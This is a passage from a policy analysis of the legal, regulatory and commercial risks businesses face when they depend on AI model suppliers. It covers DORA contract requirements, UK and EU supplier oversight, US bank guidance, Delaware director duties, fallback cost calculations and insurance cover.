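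She is right about the incentive, but the law does cover some of what the voluntary policy says. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the official framework. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to have a safeguard that did not exist, California could sue. Anthropic would have a defence if it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith. A business that had relied on the claim could also use the state's findings in its own case.

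The stronger objection is that companies still choose how much risk to accept. Just Security made this point about the EU and the states in April 2026. California and New York can't halt a release, and the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify by how much. Signatories to the Code of Practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might release a model only if its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests, while another might accept 95% and defend that choice in its documents.

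Since August the Commission has been able to challenge such a choice and, in a serious case, take the model off the market. The American states lack this check. But until the Commission uses it, developers and their customers can only guess which choices it will object to.

Gallagher would rather have outsiders write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes the opposing view that AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best safety practices. An expert board would answer part of his objection because it could revise its rules faster than a legislature.

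Better standards for catastrophic risk would still do little for most business customers. The frameworks contain no promises about notice, refunds or appeals, so a law that enforces every word of them adds nothing on those points. The rights that customers do have are as follows:

| Right | California and New York | EU AI Act | EU Data Act, if it covers hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The same published frameworks and risk summaries as everyone else | Technical information, for firms that build on a model | Which data the customer can take when it leaves |
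| Complaint | No right to a decision | To the Commission, for firms that build on a model; no deadline | To a national authority |
| Compensation | None | None | None for the loss of a model |
| Continuity of service | None | None; the Commission can order a withdrawal | Only while the customer is switching, normally for up to 30 days |

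## What do financial regulators require of firms that depend on an AI supplier?

The EU makes banks and insurers responsible for getting adequate terms from their technology suppliers. If a firm uses a model for important work, its contract must provide for audits, performance targets and enough time to switch suppliers. Anthropic's standard terms fall well short of these requirements. American regulators give banks only non-binding guidance, and their April 2026 guidance on models excludes generative AI. The EU and the UK also supervise the most important suppliers directly, but by early December 2026 neither had designated Anthropic or OpenAI for this supervision.

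### The contract terms that DORA requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers digital services that a firm buys on an ongoing basis, including models that run on a developer's servers. The firm remains fully responsible for its own legal duties, so an insurer that pays claims late can't use a model outage as an excuse.

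Article 30 lists what every contract must contain, including a description of the service, the countries where the supplier processes data, the expected service levels, and termination rights with minimum notice periods. The whole contract must be in one written document that the firm can keep. Anthropic's standard contract is spread over several web pages, so it fits that rule poorly.

Stricter rules apply to a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The contract must then also include:

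- precise performance targets
- notice of any development that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them
- rights for the firm and its regulators to inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere.

For these functions, Article 28 also requires an exit plan. The firm has to identify alternatives, work out how to switch without disrupting its clients, and test the plan. The plan must cover a decline in service quality as well as complete failure.

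Suppose the regional insurer from the earlier example is in Belgium. If its program only drafts letters that staff check, the insurer could reasonably decide that the function isn't critical, because staff could write the letters themselves. If the program also pays claims without review, the stricter rules probably apply. The insurer makes this judgement first, but its supervisor can disagree.

### A transition period and Anthropic's standard terms

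DORA requires the transition period to be adequate for the complexity of the service, but doesn't set a specific length. Suppose a bank uses Claude to screen payments for fraud and needs six months to test and approve a replacement. Anthropic can end its standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, which would leave the bank five months short. Anthropic can also suspend access without advance notice. If the bank signed those terms unchanged for this purpose, it would not comply with Article 30.

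The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement came closer to meeting regulators' requirements, because OpenAI could not end it without cause. But a bank would still need OpenAI to promise to continue the service after the agreement ended.

After the US government's order, a good exit plan would have helped a German bank more than a transition clause, particularly if the bank had already approved an older Claude model as a fallback. Even a generous transition clause could not have kept Claude Fable 5 available to the bank.

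### Can a bank comply without negotiating?

A bank that uses a model for a critical function probably can't comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) by accepting Anthropic's standard terms. It would need an amendment, which large banks have a fair chance of getting. Since every financial firm in the EU needs much the same clauses, a developer can write them once and offer them to all. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft already offer financial customers terms written for DORA.

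A small insurer has the same duties as a larger firm but much less bargaining power. DORA gives it a good reason to ask for a transition period but doesn't oblige the developer to agree. If the developer refuses, the insurer must find another supplier or keep the model out of critical work. If it signs without one, its supervisor can penalise it but not the developer.

Buying through a cloud provider solves part of the problem, because the bank gets a supplier that is used to regulators and offers uptime guarantees. But Anthropic's terms still apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and a right to inspect AWS does not by itself let the bank inspect Anthropic. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as part of its own service, which makes it easier to put the required terms in one contract. No cloud provider can keep selling a model that the developer has to withdraw, as happened with Fable 5.

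Firms must consider their dependence on a model's developer even if they buy from another software company, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Under the EU's 2025 rules on subcontracting, the Belgian insurer's contract for a critical function must extend audit rights to cover the subcontractors that support the function. This is difficult for the insurer because its vendor, itself a small customer, would have to obtain those rights from Anthropic.

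An open-weight model on the bank's own servers avoids most of these problems. The bank would have to run and secure the model, and the model might be weaker, but it could still be a sensible fallback in an exit plan.

### Why regulators worry about shared suppliers

One firm's exit plan may not work if every other firm has the same plan. Suppose 30 banks use Claude and all name OpenAI as their fallback. Each plan could pass when tested alone, but if Anthropic had to withdraw Claude one evening, all 30 would ask OpenAI for extra capacity at once, and OpenAI might not have enough.

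European Central Bank (ECB) research published on 18 November 2026 found that reliance on a few AI providers could expose financial firms to shared risks even when they used the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, if a bank uses Claude to score loans and an asset manager uses it to pick shares, a Claude outage would stop both tasks.

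Ordinary technology suppliers already cause many failures. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The ECB traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to suppliers, and found that malicious actions made up a fairly small share of major incidents (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). These figures cover different kinds of incident, and neither separates AI developers from other suppliers. They are therefore better evidence of the general need to supervise suppliers than of how dangerous dependence on AI is today.

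The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires each firm to assess its own dependence on a supplier. Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to regulators, who can therefore see contracts across firms, including those a bank can't see because they belong to its rivals.

### Direct supervision in the EU

According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities used those registers to choose the first "critical" suppliers. They designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025. The list includes large cloud providers, data centre and network companies, and makers of financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

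The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that specialises in frontier models, although Google Cloud belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind and sells the Gemini models.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of suppliers under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Developers don't have to wait for the officials, because a supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

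If the authorities designated Anthropic, one of them would become its lead overseer. The overseer could demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on the contract terms that Anthropic offers financial firms. It could therefore tell Anthropic that 30 days' notice of termination is too short for banks. If Anthropic then changed its standard terms, other customers might benefit too.

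Anthropic could refuse to follow a recommendation from the overseer. It would have 60 days to say whether it would comply or explain why not, and the overseer could make an inadequate response public. The overseer can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation. The maximum penalty is 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, charged each day for up to six months. Based on Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, that would be about $1.2 million a day.

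As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier or end their contracts. Such an order would put heavy pressure on a developer with many financial customers, but those customers would lose access to the model.

The EU's reach outside Europe is also limited. An overseer can inspect premises in San Francisco only if the company consents and the US authorities don't object. Risk managers had already questioned how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). Staffing is another constraint. PayTechLaw expected the three authorities to start with about 30 supervisors for the 19 suppliers, though national regulators also contribute staff.

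### The UK's critical third parties

In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers after consulting the regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the designated suppliers. This oversight began on 13 July 2026 with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

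Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers, as well as cloud companies, as critical third parties, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury has not yet designated a specialist AI developer, but it plans further designations on a rolling basis, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

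Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that the regulators' rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. The supplier must then tell affected firms about serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to any service the financial system depends on. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, British banks would benefit from these duties without having to negotiate for them. A software company or hospital using the same model would not get this protection.

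Regulators also expect British banks and insurers themselves to secure audit rights for important outsourcing and to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one caused by a supplier's sudden failure. The withdrawal of Fable 5 would have been a good test of such a plan.

Both the EU and the UK designate suppliers for direct supervision based on how much financial firms depend on them. This avoids burdening small companies that few banks use, but supervision starts only once many firms already rely on a supplier, perhaps on its standard terms. AI use can spread through banks faster than the registers record it. The registers may also understate dependence on a developer whose model is built into another company's software, because firms need to list subcontractors only for critical functions.

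### American guidance on models

The three main US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. They are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies use "model" to mean a method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as a formula for scoring loan applicants.

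The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. Even when a supplier does not share its code, data or methods, sound practice under the guidance is for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, and to keep checking that the model is accurate and suits its purpose.

This guidance doesn't apply to Claude or GPT, because a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the footnote says only that a bank's general risk management should guide its controls.

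This exclusion is defensible, because a bank could hardly examine the data Anthropic used to train Claude, and applying the guidance in full might have discouraged banks from using Claude. But the advice on monitoring would work well for a language model, because a bank can check Claude's answers without seeing its training data. The agencies could have kept that advice for generative AI and dropped the rest.

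The agencies also dropped a useful piece of the 2011 guidance, which told banks to have contingency plans in case a supplier's model was no longer available. The new section on suppliers has no equivalent. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 less than two months after the agencies published that section.

The new guidance is also weak for the models it does cover. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

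Separate guidance on outside suppliers covers AI developers more naturally. The current version, from 2023, discusses audit rights, contingency plans and ending contracts. In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing it with a less prescriptive text. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the new text would be non-binding and that comments are open until 16 December.

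By June, bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following President Trump's September order. The framework's 16 components include supplier risk and resilience. It sensibly suggests classifying risk by possible consequences, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be more dangerous than a powerful model that only drafts internal documents.

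The OCC's framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). An examiner might therefore ask a bank what it would do if Claude became unavailable, but no rule defines an adequate answer. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

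Flexible guidance lets a bank try a new model without first negotiating a long contract, but it also gives the bank less leverage. A European bank can tell Anthropic that the law bars the bank from using Claude for a critical function unless their contract includes a transition period. An American bank that wants the same clause has to persuade Anthropic that the bank's business is worth the concession.

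## How have the boards of companies that buy AI responded?

Outside regulated industries such as banking, almost no rules specify how a company should prepare for losing an AI supplier, so its directors decide. More large companies now make a board committee responsible for AI, and most list AI as a risk in their annual reports. There is much less evidence that they have prepared for losing access to a model, and American company law puts little pressure on them to do so.

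### What directors owe

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires their directors to oversee the business. The usual test comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored the problems it revealed.

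Directors can be held liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were neglecting their duty. In August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed in a case about Boeing that even gross negligence does not meet this standard. Many company charters also protect directors from paying damages for negligence.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The shareholders usually have to show first, using specific facts, that at least half of the board could not decide fairly whether the company should sue. A customer harmed when the company's AI stops working can't bring this kind of claim.

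Delaware judges also treat legal risk differently from business risk. Directors may not choose to break the law, but taking commercial risks is part of their job. In 2022 the court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after a serious cyberattack on the company. The judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed liability "based solely on failure to monitor business risk", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Decision on Caremark Liability for Cybersecurity Failure* (2022). He could imagine such liability only in an extreme case.

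Relying on one AI supplier is normally a business risk. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an AI oversight claim by mid-May 2026. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the oversight duty applies as soon as a company deploys AI, because AI creates legal, operational and compliance risks. That is probably right in that directors need some way to hear about those risks, but the SolarWinds and Boeing rulings suggest that a court would rarely hold them liable for accepting an operational one.

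### What would count as ignoring a warning?

The Boeing case involved warnings about a critical supplier. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel's bolts and not put them back after repairing faulty rivets in the fuselage, which was made by the supplier, Spirit. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, including reports of defects in Spirit's fuselages. According to one report to the board, Boeing would set up about twelve repair stations to fix the defects.

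Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the claim. She treated many of the reports as warnings about business risk, "yellow flags" at most, and noted that management had been working on the problems. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a particular disaster. It must also resemble what later went wrong and be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

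The directors must also have actually known about the warning. In March 2026 the same court dismissed a claim against the board of B. Riley, a financial firm that lost heavily on a deal with a businessman later implicated in fraud at another company. In *Marchner v. Riley*, Will (2026) rejected the argument that the directors "should have" spotted the problems and held that they had no duty to monitor a separate company's internal compliance. The directors of a firm that buys Claude would therefore almost certainly not be liable for failing to discover that Anthropic had tested it badly.

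Suppose a health insurer incorporated in Delaware uses one model to process urgent claims, which it must by law decide within 72 hours. A slide listing "AI supplier concentration" as a medium risk, with a plan to reduce it, would be a yellow flag. Now suppose the head of compliance reports that a four-day outage made the insurer miss the legal deadline on 4,000 claims, that it still has no fallback, and that the next long outage will have the same result. If the directors read this and knowingly did nothing, shareholders would have a much stronger case after the next outage.

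Some claims succeed or at least survive. An earlier suit over Boeing's safety oversight ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. In January 2026 the Delaware court let a claim involving sexual misconduct proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

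The Boeing ruling gives boards a good reason to keep records. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend clear committee responsibilities, a process for escalating warnings and written evidence of follow-up. Their firm represented Boeing, but the opinion supports the advice. Under the ruling, a board would also face little risk of liability if it discussed its dependence on Claude every quarter, recorded the discussions carefully and never paid for a fallback.

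### What boards disclose

The accounting firm EY studied annual reports and proxy statements (the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote) filed by 80 of the Fortune 100 companies up to 31 July 2025. Of these companies, 40% disclosed that at least one board committee oversees AI, up from 11% a year earlier, and 21% named the audit committee (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*).

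*Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) notes that these disclosures are voluntary. Some of the increase may therefore reflect changes in what companies publish rather than in how their boards work. The Fortune 100 is also a poor guide to the boards of mid-sized manufacturers.

The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in annual reports filed by 15 August 2025, compared with 12% in 2023. It later put the 2025 figure at 83%, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

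Far fewer companies mention their suppliers. Only 18, under 4% of the index, described exposure to vendors and other outside firms when they discussed AI and cybersecurity, according to Carrier Management (2025). That count covers only security weaknesses, and a company worried that a developer might withdraw a model could have said so elsewhere in its report. The research therefore doesn't show how many large companies disclose that they could lose an AI supplier.

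Few directors know much about AI. The Conference Board found that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. EY's study found at least one such director at 35% of companies. The two findings are roughly consistent, because with about 11 directors on each board, 2.7% of directors would be enough to put one expert on about 30% of boards.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, suggests that this will not change quickly. When choosing the next board member, only 27% of directors considered specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity, very important, while 81% considered fit with the board's culture very important. A board can ask what would happen if Claude became unavailable without having a machine learning researcher as a member, but it needs someone who can judge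 the answer.

Shareholders have put little pressure on boards over this. Proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, could change that. Glass Lewis, one of the two biggest, added AI to its American guidelines for 2025, but said it would generally consider recommending votes against directors only after poor oversight of AI had materially harmed shareholders. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2026), from an affiliate of the other big adviser, found that companies were still in the early stages of putting AI oversight into practice.

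Information about asset managers' own policies is out of date. EY could find voting guidelines for 11 of the 15 largest managers in the US for its *2026 audit committee priorities* (2025), and all but one set dated from 2024. None of those could have reflected the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5.

### How much would it hurt to lose a supplier?

The most striking figures come from Zapier, which sells software that connects businesses' applications to several developers' models. It surveyed 542 American executives and other decision-makers at organisations that pay for AI, between 30 January and 6 February 2026. The survey asked what would happen if their main AI vendor's services "ended tomorrow", according to Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*:

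| Expected result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 6% |
| Less efficient, but core functions keep working | 20% |
| At least one key function stops working properly | 47% |
| Relies on AI vendors for most or all operations | 27% |

The question was about a complete and sudden loss, not a change of policy, so the figures don't show how many firms a new usage rule would disrupt. Zapier also benefits if businesses worry about relying on one vendor.

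The same survey has better evidence on switching, because two-thirds of respondents had already tried to move between AI platforms. Although 89% of respondents believed they could change vendors within four weeks, 58% of those who had tried said the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* draws on a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries, which IBM and Oxford Economics conducted between February and April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Of those executives, 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model, and 81% expected a seven-day outage at that vendor to have a severe or critical impact. Only 9% said they had an excellent understanding of what their AI systems depended on. That makes the other answers less reliable, since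 a firm that doesn't know where it uses a model can't accurately predict the effect of losing it.

IBM sells in this market too, and both surveys rely on executives' opinions. Records from drills, in which a firm switches off its main AI model and measures what stops working, would be much better evidence, but companies have little reason to publish them.

In IBM's survey, 45% of firms already used two or three vendors, and 28% used at least four. But a deliberate plan to reduce risk ranked last among the reasons IBM analysed, behind causes such as departments buying separately. If a company's marketing team uses GPT and its lawyers use Claude, the company has two suppliers but may have no fallback for either team.

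### What the main protections cost

Before paying for a fallback, a firm has to find out where it uses AI. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Forrester advised companies to list every process tied to one specific model and to ask software suppliers which models their products contain. This mostly takes staff time. The regional insurer from the earlier example could start by asking its vendor which model its claims program uses, how soon the vendor will pass on a retirement notice, and whether the vendor has tested a replacement.

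**Some companies use a second supplier and reroute requests automatically.** They put software called a gateway between their programs and the models. If one developer's model stops responding, the gateway sends requests to another's. Sri Lanka Telecom's head of AI and data told IBM that the company built a gateway after frequent changes by its suppliers forced it to keep reworking its products.

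The gateway is often the cheap part of adding a second supplier. The firm also has to write and maintain instructions for both models, put the new supplier through legal and security checks, and handle the typical mistakes of each model. The gateway is also one more system that can fail. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% cost increase to keep several vendors if it gave them more strategic freedom. That increase would be $240,000 a year for a firm spending $100,000 a month on models, and executives may be less willing to budget for it than their survey answers suggest.

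A fallback needs regular testing because one that worked in January may not work in June, after changes to both models and the firm's own software. A firm that handles 20,000 letters a month could run 2% of them through both models and have someone compare the results. At three minutes each, the 400 comparisons would take 20 hours a month. An occasional drill would find problems that a comparison misses, such as a forgotten program that still calls the old model directly.

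A firm that buys through a cloud provider can use several developers' models from one account, so adding a second developer takes less paperwork. This arrangement protects the firm well against one developer's technical faults, but not against a failure of the cloud. It also does not help if a developer has to withdraw a model everywhere, as happened with Fable 5.

Almost any customer would benefit from negotiating longer notice of model retirements and the right to stop paying a minimum commitment when a model is withdrawn. A large customer may have to promise more spending or a longer term in return, which makes it harder to leave. In Zapier's survey, 29% of firms negotiated shorter or more flexible contracts instead. These make it easier to leave, but the provider can raise the price at every renewal. Even good contract terms don't give a firm a working model during an outage.

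A firm can run an open-weight model in-house as a backup. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. They are probably good enough to draft claims letters, but the gap could matter for difficult programming. The firm has to rent or buy powerful servers, which are expensive to leave idle if it keeps them only for emergencies. Renting them on the day of an outage is cheaper, but there may be none available.

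The firm also takes over most of the developer's security work. It must keep the servers patched, control who can use the model, confirm that the downloaded files are genuine and add its own filters for dangerous or confidential output. Even then, it may not be able to tell whether somebody trained hidden behaviour into the model.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Forrester warns American firms that moving to a Chinese or European supplier replaces one government's influence with another's, though it still suggests foreign suppliers as a backup. This is less of a concern when a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because it doesn't have to send the developer any data and the developer can't switch off its copy. But the firm's clients might still object to a Chinese model.

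### When does a standby pay for itself?

Suppose a software firm loses $40,000 each day its main model is unavailable, and needs ten days to move to another supplier from scratch. If it also spends $50,000 on rushed engineering and extra checks, one long interruption costs it $450,000.

The firm could instead keep a tested fallback that staff switch on by hand. This costs $20,000 a year and cuts the lost days from ten to two, so an interruption costs $130,000 ($80,000 in lost business plus the same $50,000). Automatic rerouting requires a standby that costs $80,000 a year, but the firm loses almost no time, so an interruption costs only the $50,000.

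The expected annual cost is the price of the standby plus the chance of a long interruption multiplied by the remaining loss:

| Chance of a long interruption in a year | No standby | Manual fallback | Automatic rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $22,500 | $26,500 | $82,500 |
| 20% | $90,000 | $46,000 | $90,000 |
| 50% | $225,000 | $85,000 | $105,000 |

The manual fallback saves $320,000 per interruption, so it pays for itself if the chance of an interruption is above 6.25% a year, or about one every 16 years. Automatic rerouting is cheaper than having no standby if the chance is above 20%. It is cheaper than the manual fallback only above 75%, because it costs an extra $60,000 every year and saves another $80,000 only when an interruption happens.

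Short outages could change that result. Anthropic reported about 20 hours of disruption to its API over 90 days in early 2026, or about 81 hours a year at that rate. At $40,000 a day, the firm would lose $135,000 of business. Even if it recovered half of that later, rerouting would save it $67,500 a year, more than the extra $60,000 it costs. A manual fallback that takes two days to start doesn't help in a three-hour outage. Automatic rerouting therefore makes sense for a customer service chatbot that has to answer immediately, while a program that drafts letters can usually wait a few hours.

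A standby is worth less if it might fail at the same time as the main supplier. If a quarter of long interruptions also affected the second supplier, perhaps because one government order covered both, the manual fallback would save $240,000 on average and the break-even chance would rise to about 8%.

Nobody has enough history to estimate the chance of a long interruption. But model retirements are nearly certain, and a firm that regularly tests replacements will find each one easier, so the manual fallback is worth more than the table shows. A small firm that could not survive a $450,000 loss should also be willing to pay more than the expected saving, as people do for fire insurance.

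### Insurance

Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss, but boards have been slow to look into it. Ruiz (2026) concludes in the *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* that many boards lack the skills and insurance readiness for AI risks. WTW, which published the survey, is an insurance broker and would gain if boards bought more cover.

Some insurers are also reducing what ordinary policies cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. If a furniture shop's chatbot gave a customer bad assembly instructions and a shelf fell on her, a policy with the exclusion might not pay.

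The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. If a board accepted it, the directors' own insurance might not cover a lawsuit over the company's use of AI.

Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling it through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Such a policy might pay out if the share of letters a system sorted correctly fell from 96% when the cover began to 85%. The firm needs reliable records of the original performance to prove the decline, so the monthly tests described above would also help with a claim.

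The most relevant insurance for an interruption is usually the "dependent business interruption" cover in a cyber policy, which pays for income a firm loses when a supplier's systems fail. It often applies only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. The 20 hours of disruption that Anthropic reported could therefore lead to no payment if they consisted of many short incidents.

Nineteen days without a model would easily outlast the waiting period, but a policy might still not cover a withdrawal like Fable 5's. Anthropic's systems had not failed, and many policies exclude losses from government orders. The insurer could also argue that the firm should have limited its loss by switching to Opus 4.8, which kept working. Before relying on a policy, a board should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the AI developer counts as a covered supplier and whether the policy pays when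 a supplier withdraws a working model.
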